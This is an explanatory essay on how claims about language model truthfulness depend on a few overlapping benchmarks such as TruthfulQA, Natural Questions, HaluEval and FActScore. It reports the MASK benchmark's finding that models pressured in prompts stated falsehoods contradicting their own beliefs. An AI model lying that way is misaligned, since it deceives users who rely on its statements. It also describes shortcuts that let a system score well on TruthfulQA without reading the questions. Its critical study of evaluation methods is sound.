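# How far findings about language model truthfulness depend on a few benchmarks

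## What does a claim that a model is truthful rest on?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. The output is usually fluent, but nothing in the basic procedure guarantees that it is true. Models give wrong dates, cite court cases that never took place and add details to summaries that are not in the original documents. This is commonly called hallucination, which means stating as fact something that is false or that the evidence at hand does not support.

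Researchers try to measure how often models hallucinate, build tools that detect hallucinations, and train models to hallucinate less. Most readers see the results as a single claim, such as "method X reduces hallucination" or "the new model is more truthful". Each claim rests on a test in which someone chose prompts, ran a model on them, scored the answers and averaged the scores. A benchmark is a test with fixed questions and a fixed scoring method that many groups can run.

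Inconsistent vocabulary makes the results harder to interpret. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of "hallucination" and found no consistent usage. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 natural language processing papers that found the same inconsistency. It therefore helps to define the terms with an example.

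### One answer, four properties

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose training data ends in September 2023. In December 2024, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021, although Paris had hosted the Games a few months earlier. To extend the example, suppose the user had also pasted in a 2022 news article that calls Tokyo the most recent Games.

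| Property | Point of comparison | The answer "Tokyo, 2021" |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The world, in practice a chosen reference source | Fails |
| Faithfulness | The document supplied to the model | Passes |
| Honesty | What the model internally represents as true | Passes, if Tokyo is also the latest Games in its internal record |
| Truthfulness | The world, over many answers | Counts against the model |

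Truthfulness is a tendency, so one answer can't show whether a model is truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in avoiding falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. An answer can also be factual but unfaithful to the document it is supposed to report. In another case from Bang and colleagues, the supplied document places the 2024 Games on Mars, but when the user asks what the document says, the model answers Paris.

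Whether "Tokyo, 2021" is a hallucination depends on the definition. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) would include it, because it counts conflict with real-world facts as one of two main types of hallucination. Bang and colleagues would exclude it, because they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. The choice of definition affects the remedy, since declining to answer when confidence is low will reduce a model's hallucinations but will not add to its knowledge. TruthfulQA is a well-known set of questions on which models tend to repeat plausible misinformation. On the narrower definition it measures factuality, and Bang and colleagues complain that people often mistake it for a hallucination test.

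Honesty is the hardest of the four to test, because the tester needs some access to what the model "believes". One approach is to infer this from the model's behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave models prompts that pressured them to make a false statement, for instance in a grant proposal or a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treated a consistent answer as the belief, and counted a lie when the earlier statement contradicted it. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty tended to fall (−0.60), which a benchmark that scored only correct answers would not have shown.

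The other method is to look inside the network. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to separate, for example, true statements from false ones. Researchers using either method must defend the assumption that steady answers or readable activations amount to something worth calling belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into a model's beliefs.

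### From a set of prompts to a sentence

In September 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". The higher figure was for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This apparent fact about the two models rests on a series of steps, each of which relies on an assumption.

A claim that a model is truthful assumes that the test prompts represent some wider population of uses. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a single test, built from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI says that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use and that nobody should read them as production rates. If Sol was one of those earlier models, the test also over-represents prompts on which Sol failed, and a new model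 of equal ability would score better than Sol on it.

**Responses.** The assumption here is that the tested configuration is the one people use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of the launch announcement. Within about a day, Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is believable, and such variation matters a good deal when the rate itself is only a few points. Astra's rate is about two thirds lower than Sol's using the original figures (4.2% against 12.2%), and nearly four fifths lower using the temporary ones (2% against 9.4%).

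A claim that a model is truthful rests on correct labels, the decisions about which answers contain an error. Often a language model, called an LLM judge, makes these decisions in place of a person. Ren and colleagues checked their automated pipeline by hand on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. Labeling errors distort the measured hallucination rate more as models improve. Suppose a judge catches every hallucination but also flags 3% of good answers. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate will be about 32%. If the true rate is 4%, the measured rate will be almost 7%, and about four in ten of the flagged answers will be fine.

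To turn labels on a model's statements into a score, evaluators must choose whether to score individual claims or whole responses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) gives both rates for the same answers. Its older model o3 got 12.7% of individual claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. o3 therefore did slightly better on claims but worse on responses, though gaps that small may be noise. FActScore, a popular measure for biographies, instead takes the share of short statements in each response that a reference source supports, then averages those shares across responses.

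The average also depends on how it counts abstentions, where a model refuses to answer or says it does not know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Whether that makes it more truthful depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a factual-recall test, and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, fifteenth for non-hallucination rate, which penalises a wrong answer where the model could have admitted ignorance.

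An average also has a margin of error, and calculating it requires the number of test items. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that the Astra card omits this number for the hallucination test. The 95% margin on a measured 4.2% would be roughly 1.8 percentage points either way with 500 independent items, and about 0.6 with 5,000.

The last assumption is that the score tracks the property named in the claim. The sentence that states the claim usually mentions only a "hallucination rate" and omits the flagged conversations, the settings, the grading rule and the unit.

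Some claims are instead about a detector, meaning a method (such as a probe) that predicts whether a given output is a hallucination. The usual score for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends on the dataset as well as the detector. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinations the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucination has the higher score in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the dataset also included two easy correct answers that the detector scored at 0.1, eleven of the twelve pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would rise to 0.92, with no change to the detector.

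### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists faced these problems long ago with intelligence and personality tests, and evaluation researchers have borrowed their terms. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. External validity is how far a result holds for untested prompts, domains and models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test with good construct validity under one condition may not measure the same thing under another.

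In the chain above, external validity concerns the link from the chosen prompts and settings to everything outside them. Construct validity concerns the link from the score to the property it is meant to measure. It also concerns the labels, because a grader who rewards agreement with an outdated encyclopedia is measuring that agreement rather than truthfulness.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give this a compact form. Write M(F) for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the extra assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. Then

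M(F) ∧ A → I

Benchmark scores alone imply very little about whether a model is truthful. The claim follows only when the scores are combined with assumptions, which enter in three steps. The first step, generalization, goes from the test items to new items of the same kind. It is safe if the items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The second, extrapolation, extends the result to other relevant benchmarks and needs evidence that performance holds up across them. The third, conceptualization, extends it to the task itself and needs an argument, rather than statistics, that the questions, the data and the metric capture what "truthful" means.

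For Astra, generalization would support a claim about other flagged conversations, and extrapolation would extend it to material such as medical questions or biographies. Only conceptualization would support the unqualified claim that Astra "hallucinates less." A failure at any step can undermine the broad claim but leave a narrower one intact, so the authors advise stating the intended inference first and then narrowing it to fit the evidence.

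### How 445 benchmark papers handled the problem

The best evidence on how often researchers defend these steps is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then coded each paper for the property it set out to measure, the task, the metric and the claims.

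Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the property they were measuring, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 12.3% of the papers, all the test items came from data that happened to be easy to get (a convenience sample), and another 27.0% did this for part of the set. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

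Some of these figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 papers and agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper had defined the property it measured, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Agreement on the sampling method was also little better than chance. The 78.2% is therefore a rough estimate, since experts disagree about which papers define their property. The review also covers coding, reasoning and many other subjects, so its figures describe the field as a whole rather than truthfulness tests in particular. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which would exclude the test behind the Astra figure.

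The eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues follow the chain quite closely. Authors should define the property and measure it without mixing in other skills, such as obedience to a strict output format. They should sample items that represent the whole task. If they reuse an older dataset, they should report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions. They should also check whether test items have leaked into training data, compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

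### Benchmark monoculture as a hypothesis

All of this applies to a single benchmark, but a field has an additional problem if most of its papers rely on the same few. *Position* (2026), an essay on research culture in machine learning, adopts the phrase "epistemic monoculture" from Koch and Peterson, who studied how benchmarks came to dominate the discipline. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays their argument that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to a proven method.

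In truthfulness research, benchmark monoculture would mean relying on a few similar datasets, so that the findings share the same blind spots. This hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the evidence is concentrated, which can be tested by counting which datasets papers use. The second is that conclusions change when the dataset changes, and testing that requires running the same methods on different data and comparing the results.

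The first part can be true without the second, as it was in computer vision. For years the field measured its progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Rankings also held up on several other image collections. Relying so heavily on one benchmark had done considerable harm to claims about how often a model is wrong, but little to claims that one model beats another.

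## Which datasets does the evidence rest on, and how concentrated is it?

The best counts of dataset use across machine learning come from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used it to study computer vision and natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. In NLP, as many papers used the most popular 10% of datasets as used the other 90%. Age probably explains part of this gap, because older datasets have had more time to gain users. Among NLP datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, as many papers used the top 22% as used the rest.

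Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Suppose papers on some task use n datasets, dataset i gets xᵢ uses, and the average is x̄. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every dataset is used equally and close to 1 if a single dataset gets nearly all the use. Across 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, the median reached 0.60 in 2020. That is about as unequal as incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

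NLP was a partial exception because concentration rose more slowly there and researchers mostly built datasets for their own tasks. The median NLP community borrowed datasets from another task 27.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the median computer vision community.

Both counts end before ChatGPT made hallucination a large research topic, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for hallucination research since.

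### A tally of eight papers

A small tally of the datasets used in eight papers gives a rough idea of how concentrated the evidence is. The papers came from a literature search and date from February 2025 to May 2026, and each one tests ways to detect or reduce hallucinations and lists its datasets. They are *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025), *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025), *MALM* (2025), *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), *HalluScan* (2026) and *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026). Each dataset counts once per paper, and Natural Questions includes its shortened version, NQ-Open.

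| Dataset | Papers using it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 5 |
| HaluEval | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 |
| SQuAD | 3 |
| MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HotpotQA, FEVER, CoQA, CNN/Daily Mail | 1 each |

The four most-used datasets account for 21 of the 30 uses, and each of the eight papers uses at least two of them. Only HaluEval and TruthfulQA target hallucination or truthfulness, and two papers use neither. The borrowing rate, calculated with Koch and colleagues' formula, is 57%, about twice that of a typical NLP community.

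The tally is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the eight papers are not a random sample and a search probably favours papers that name famous datasets. Even in a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly all. With the usual correction for small samples, the Gini coefficient is 0.44, below the 0.60 median. Koch and colleagues excluded tasks with fewer than ten papers because the measure is unreliable there, so the 0.44 deserves little weight. Still, the tally gives no reason to think hallucination research is more concentrated than the rest of machine learning.

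The sample also omits PopQA and biography prompts, though both are popular. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) tested a detector on PopQA, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used both to test a training method. The tally supports only the modest claim that it is easy to find papers that present several datasets as broad evidence but whose datasets overlap heavily with one another's.

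### What the recurring datasets contain

Most of these datasets fall into a few genres: quiz questions, search queries, questions about named entities, planted errors, common misconceptions and short biographies.

| Dataset | Prompts | Size | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | About 95,000 questions | Quiz websites, with evidence from Wikipedia and the web |
| NQ-Open | Google searches | 3,610 in the usual test set | Wikipedia |
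| PopQA | Template questions about entities | 14,267 | Wikidata |
| SimpleQA | Hard questions with short answers | 4,326 | The web, chiefly Wikipedia |
| SimpleQA Verified | Corrected selection from SimpleQA | 1,000 | As for SimpleQA |
| HaluEval | Mostly answers with planted errors | 35,000 | Older datasets and user queries |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | Wikipedia for about 60% of questions |
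| FActScore | Requests for a biography | 183 people | Wikipedia |

TriviaQA and Natural Questions began as reading tests, in which a program had to find the answer in a given passage. Hallucination researchers usually remove the passage, ask the model to answer from memory and count a wrong answer as a hallucination. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, for example, uses the 3,610 NQ-Open questions without their passages. The change matters for construct validity because a model that never learned a fact gets the same label as one that learned it but misstated it. A correct answer that the reference list omits can also count as a hallucination.

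PopQA is built from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. It uses fixed templates for 16 kinds of relation to turn entries that link a subject to an object, such as a person to an occupation, into questions. It also records how many people view each entity's Wikipedia page, which makes it useful for studying obscure subjects. The drawback is that thousands of questions differ only in the name.

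OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Its trainers wrote questions with a single undisputed answer that should not change over time, and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The questions also had to cause errors in OpenAI's models at the time, so a low score partly reflects how OpenAI chose them. Google researchers later produced SimpleQA Verified by removing near-duplicates, rebalancing the topics and correcting wrong labels. It improves on the original but isn't an independent test, because its questions come from the same set.

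HaluEval, from 2023, includes 5,000 ChatGPT answers to ordinary user queries, which people labelled. For the other 30,000 examples, ChatGPT was instructed to write a plausible but wrong response based on material from existing question-answering, dialogue and summarisation datasets. Most of the "hallucinations" in HaluEval were therefore written on request and may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when trying to answer correctly. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, also found that wrong answers in the question-answering part average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so a detector that measured only length would do very well. Researchers who keep the questions and have a model write fresh answers avoid this problem.

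Labels such as "domain" can make a selection of these datasets look broader than it is. *HalluScan* uses 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and describes them as three high-stakes domains. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Of the eight papers, only *What are Models Thinking about?* tested faithfulness to a source text rather than factuality, using summaries of news articles.

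### Shared ancestry

Nearly all of this evidence depends at least partly on Wikipedia. SQuAD, HotpotQA, FEVER and Natural Questions all draw on its articles, and HaluEval's question-answering part reuses HotpotQA. In the tally, 27 of the 30 uses involve a dataset that depends wholly or partly on Wikipedia. The exceptions are MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CNN/Daily Mail.

Wikipedia is a reasonable reference, but language models see a lot of it in training. A model that recalls it well may do much worse on local regulations or the side effects of a new drug. Switching from TriviaQA to Natural Questions changes the style of the questions but doesn't fix this problem.

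Some datasets reuse both the texts and the labels of an earlier one. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built HalluEntity to test whether detectors can locate the wrong words within a text. They took the 183 ChatGPT biographies from FActScore and dropped those in which ChatGPT had refused to answer, which left 157. GPT-4o transferred FActScore's labels from short statements to the matching words, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. For example, if FActScore labels a man's birth date of 9 March 1941 as true and his birthplace of Ramos Mejia as false, HalluEntity labels the date as correct and the town as hallucinated. Any mistake in FActScore's labels will usually carry over to HalluEntity.

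SelfCheckGPT, a detector that samples several answers and checks whether they agree, was also tested on biographies. Its test set consists of passages GPT-3 wrote about 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. The people and labels differ from FActScore's, so this is some new evidence, but both test sets use biographies and rely on Wikipedia.

HaluBench is newer than HaluEval but consists mostly of the same data. Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come word for word from HaluEval's question-answering part, with the original labels. HaluBench also includes financial and medical material, but two thirds of its average score is still a HaluEval score, with the same length problem. If a detector does well on HaluEval, a good result on HaluBench therefore adds little evidence.

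A standard formula shows how much evidence such overlap costs. If k results all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. Four datasets whose results correlate at 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The same applies inside a dataset. HalluEntity has 18,785 labelled entities, about 120 per biography, but errors cluster because a model that knows little about a person gets many details wrong. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each biography, those entities would carry as much information as roughly 1,460 independent ones. Both correlations are made up for illustration, and papers that average over several datasets rarely estimate the real ones.

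Agreement between datasets is therefore hard to interpret. Kamat and colleagues describe TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), PopQA and TruthfulQA as testing distinct dimensions of knowledge. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), their detector's accuracy on the four was 76.8%, 74.9%, 76.5% and 76.4%. These similar scores could mean that the detector works generally, or that the four sets of questions, which were put to the model with the same brief instruction and graded in the same way, pose much the same problem.

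### TruthfulQA: misconceptions as a test

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the usual reference point for claims about truthfulness. It focuses on imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that arise because training on human text encourages a model to repeat myths that people often repeat. Larger models might produce more of them because they predict human text better.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, all written by its creators, in 38 categories that include health, law, conspiracies and fiction. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The correct answer is nothing in particular, but GPT-3 answered that you could get arthritis. The creators tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another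 380, which they did not test on the model. GPT-3 had therefore already got more than half of the benchmark's questions wrong at least some of the time.

Two outside researchers checked TruthfulQA. One looked at 100 questions and disagreed with the preferred answer on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. The often-quoted human score of 94% comes from this second researcher's answers.

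The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, reached 58%. Surprisingly, larger models generally did worse.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column doesn't fall in the same way as the better-known first column. The scoring rule counts an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" and irrelevant remarks count as true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Much of the small models' lead came from uninformative answers like the first, whereas larger models said more and most of what they added was false.

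Lin and colleagues had good evidence that imitation was part of the reason larger models did worse. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used to choose the questions. But the selection still affected GPT-3's results. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.284, slightly higher than the next largest model's 0.258.

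The tendency for larger models to be less truthful did not last. An appendix to the paper reports that newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved again at the largest sizes on the multiple-choice version, though slowly. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the TruthfulQA team in January 2025, reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models overall. Even base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, seemed to improve with size. The original finding applies to 2021 models on one unusual set of questions and should not be cited as a general law.

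The change also affects what the score means. According to the TruthfulQA team, a good score requires both background knowledge and a disposition to tell the truth. If all companies train that disposition into their models about equally well, differences in score mostly reflect knowledge.

### Passing TruthfulQA without reading the questions

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA mainly to test written answers judged by people. They also provided a cheaper multiple-choice version, which many later papers used. That version has a serious flaw that two simple rules can exploit.

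One rule discards any option that implies another. If the choices say that a song is about smoking weed, about smoking marijuana, about drug use or about lost innocence, the first two mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. The other rule picks the odd one out, because the wrong options are often variations on one myth. A decision tree can apply whichever rule leaves fewer options and guess among those. In an analysis of 256 questions, this would get 79.6% right without seeing the question, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 80.8% for the best reported result at the time. The 79.6% figure is theoretical and relies on hand labelling, and a labelling error may have made it slightly too high. A working version, in which a language model judged which options each rule removes, got 66.6%.

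The TruthfulQA team thought that hints in the answer options did not invalidate the published scores. The original method measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. Comparison becomes possible when evaluators show all the options at once, which is a later practice. To address this, the team introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible, and compared models on the two formats. They argued that if the extra options in the old multiple-choice format gave useful hints, capable models should do better on it, but nearly all did better on the new one.

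That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and much less often with five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the new format and about 69% on the old. If shortcuts doubled its success on the guessed questions from 22.4% to about 45%, it would score 78% on the old format, still below its 80% on the new one. The team's evidence makes heavy use of the shortcuts unlikely but doesn't rule out moderate use.

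In the two-option version, surface features of an answer help predict whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues described each of the 1,580 answers by six such features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, its average word length and how often it repeats words. A simple statistical classifier that used these features and never saw the questions sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Most of its predictive power came from negation. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is to be expected in a test about myths, because the right reply to a myth is often "No".

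The classifier learned these patterns from labelled TruthfulQA answers, but a model seeing the questions for the first time has had no such training. The 68.9% is therefore an estimate of what a system could exploit, not proof that models do exploit it. The risk is greater for methods that train on the benchmark. *MALM*, for example, divides TruthfulQA into 632 training questions and 158 test questions, although Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for models that had seen no examples from it.

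Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 pairs, their classifier did little better than chance, but 14 open-weight models ranked in almost the same order as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). As with ImageNet, the defect affects the scores more than the ranking.

Critics have also attacked the labels. The answers to some questions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have a passport, depend on the date, and 19 of the 256 questions in the decision-tree analysis had an unclear time frame. In reply to one complaint, a co-author of the benchmark said that it contains mistakes, as almost all benchmarks of this kind do, but that the critic had shown only one doubtful case. The co-author also said the team would do various things differently if it were starting in 2025.

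### Why researchers keep using the same datasets

The best reason to reuse a dataset is that it makes results comparable. An AUROC of 0.85 on a new dataset is hard to interpret until somebody runs the rival methods on it, whereas results on TriviaQA can be compared directly with published ones. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy for this reason. Reviewers who know TruthfulQA will also ask for results on it, and Koch and colleagues note that researchers use recognisable benchmarks to give their work legitimacy.

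Detectors tested on the same dataset are often less comparable than the shared name suggests, because they may have been tested on different questions. *The Illusion of Progress* uses 3,842 TriviaQA questions, *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* uses 7,993, and *MALM* uses 11,313 for testing after its own preprocessing.

Shared software reinforces the habit of reusing the same datasets. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* prepared TriviaQA, CoQA and SQuAD with code from an earlier paper, which had itself borrowed from another. Researchers who copy such code save weeks of work but also adopt the earlier choice of datasets. TruthfulQA is built into common testing packages such as lm-evaluation-harness and was part of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* now offers the leaderboard's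 results for 150 models on each of the 817 questions, so researchers can publish an analysis of TruthfulQA without running a model.

Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to label answers as true or false because human judgement was expensive. It agreed with people 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models that were not in its training data. They trained it on about 22,000 labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions and did not need it to work on others, so anyone who writes 800 new questions starts without such a grader.

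Reuse also has scientific benefits, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning treats its data, links reusable datasets to replication. It also reports that researchers have used medical records from a study of diabetes among the Pima people thousands of times as a toy exercise. Building more datasets may not be enough to change this reliance on reused datasets, since Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had created more datasets than they had imported but used the new ones less.

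## Why did biographies become a standard test, and what do they measure?

TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA use questions with short answers, which a grader can mark right or wrong. Chatbots usually write paragraphs, which can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. The paper therefore split each response into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and tried this method on biographies. Other researchers then adopted both the method and the biographies.

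### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages. They sampled evenly across 20 groups, defined by five levels of fame and four world regions, so obscure people probably make up a much larger share of the list than of the people users ask about. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and set aside any refusals to answer.

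InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, first split the responses into atomic facts. Human annotators then corrected the splits, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers labeled each fact "supported" if English Wikipedia backed it, "not-supported" if Wikipedia contradicted it or had no evidence for it, and "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person or built on an earlier unsupported statement.

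For a response y with a list of atomic facts A(y), and a reference source C, the score is

f(y) = (1 / |A(y)|) Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A(y)

where the bracket is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a model M over a set of prompts X is the average over the prompts it answers:

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ], for x in X

A language model might write this about Ada Lindholm, an invented botanist: "Ada Lindholm, born in 1931, was a Swedish botanist. She studied at Uppsala, taught at Lund and died in Stockholm. She wrote *Mosses of the North*, a children's book." Suppose her Wikipedia page gives her birth year as 1913 and mentions no book.

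| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Lindholm was born in 1931 | Not-supported |
| Lindholm was Swedish | Supported |
| Lindholm was a botanist | Supported |
| Lindholm studied at Uppsala | Supported |
| Lindholm taught at Lund | Supported |
| Lindholm died in Stockholm | Supported |
| Lindholm wrote *Mosses of the North* | Not-supported |
| *Mosses of the North* is a children's book | Irrelevant |

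Five of the eight facts are supported, so the response scores 62.5%. If the model scores 87.5% on a second person and declines to write about a third, its FActScore is 75%, the average of the two scores. Counting the refusal as zero would lower it to 50%.

### A genre that is easy to check

Min and colleagues state the formula's three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

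They chose biographies largely because they nearly meet these conditions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, such as dates and job titles, so there should be little to dispute. Wikipedia covers people well and is reasonably consistent about them. People also vary in nationality, profession and fame, which gives the test some breadth. The authors give no similar argument for weighting facts equally, and it's hard to think of one. Getting the reason for someone's fame wrong is a worse mistake than getting their school wrong, but each counts as one fact.

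Even for biographies, annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a claim was supported. Two people labelled the same responses for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model. About 70% of the disagreements came from real ambiguity rather than carelessness. For example, annotators could disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". He is widely known as the inventor of a metal detector, and the title of his page includes the word "inventor", but according to the same page, somebody else had invented one decades earlier.

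Wikipedia's coverage is good but incomplete. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people, all unsupported by Wikipedia, they found that three were true, including the title of a memoir. With a sample this small, the actual share of true claims could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

It makes sense to start with material that is easy to label, since a score based on disputed labels would be worth little, but this excludes much of what people ask chatbots about. Suppose a model writes that a minister resigned because of a banking scandal. The resignation and the scandal are easy to look up. The doubtful part may be whether one caused the other, which counts as at most one fact in three. Advice is even harder to check, because whether someone should take a certain drug depends on the person, so no encyclopedia page can settle it. An argument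 can consist entirely of supported facts and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Good sources also conflict on disputed matters. Min and colleagues say that FActScore does not apply to facts that are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable", or to sources that often contradict one another.

The score also ignores omissions. One of the paper's examples is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but describes her removal from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tried to measure such gaps using the same 183 people. They turned retrieved Wikipedia passages into lists of reference facts and counted how many each biography covered. On average, the biographies from six models covered only 3% to 11% of these facts. However, precision under their rules was also just 6% to 14%,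 far below the 2023 scores of much older models. These low figures probably reflect the retrieved passages at least as much as the models, so they are poor evidence of how complete the biographies were.

### What the 2023 scores consisted of

Min and colleagues had people label biographies from three systems. InstructGPT and ChatGPT generated them without a search engine, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with one. The shares of facts below exclude refusals.

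| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Facts per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Not-supported facts | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant facts | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
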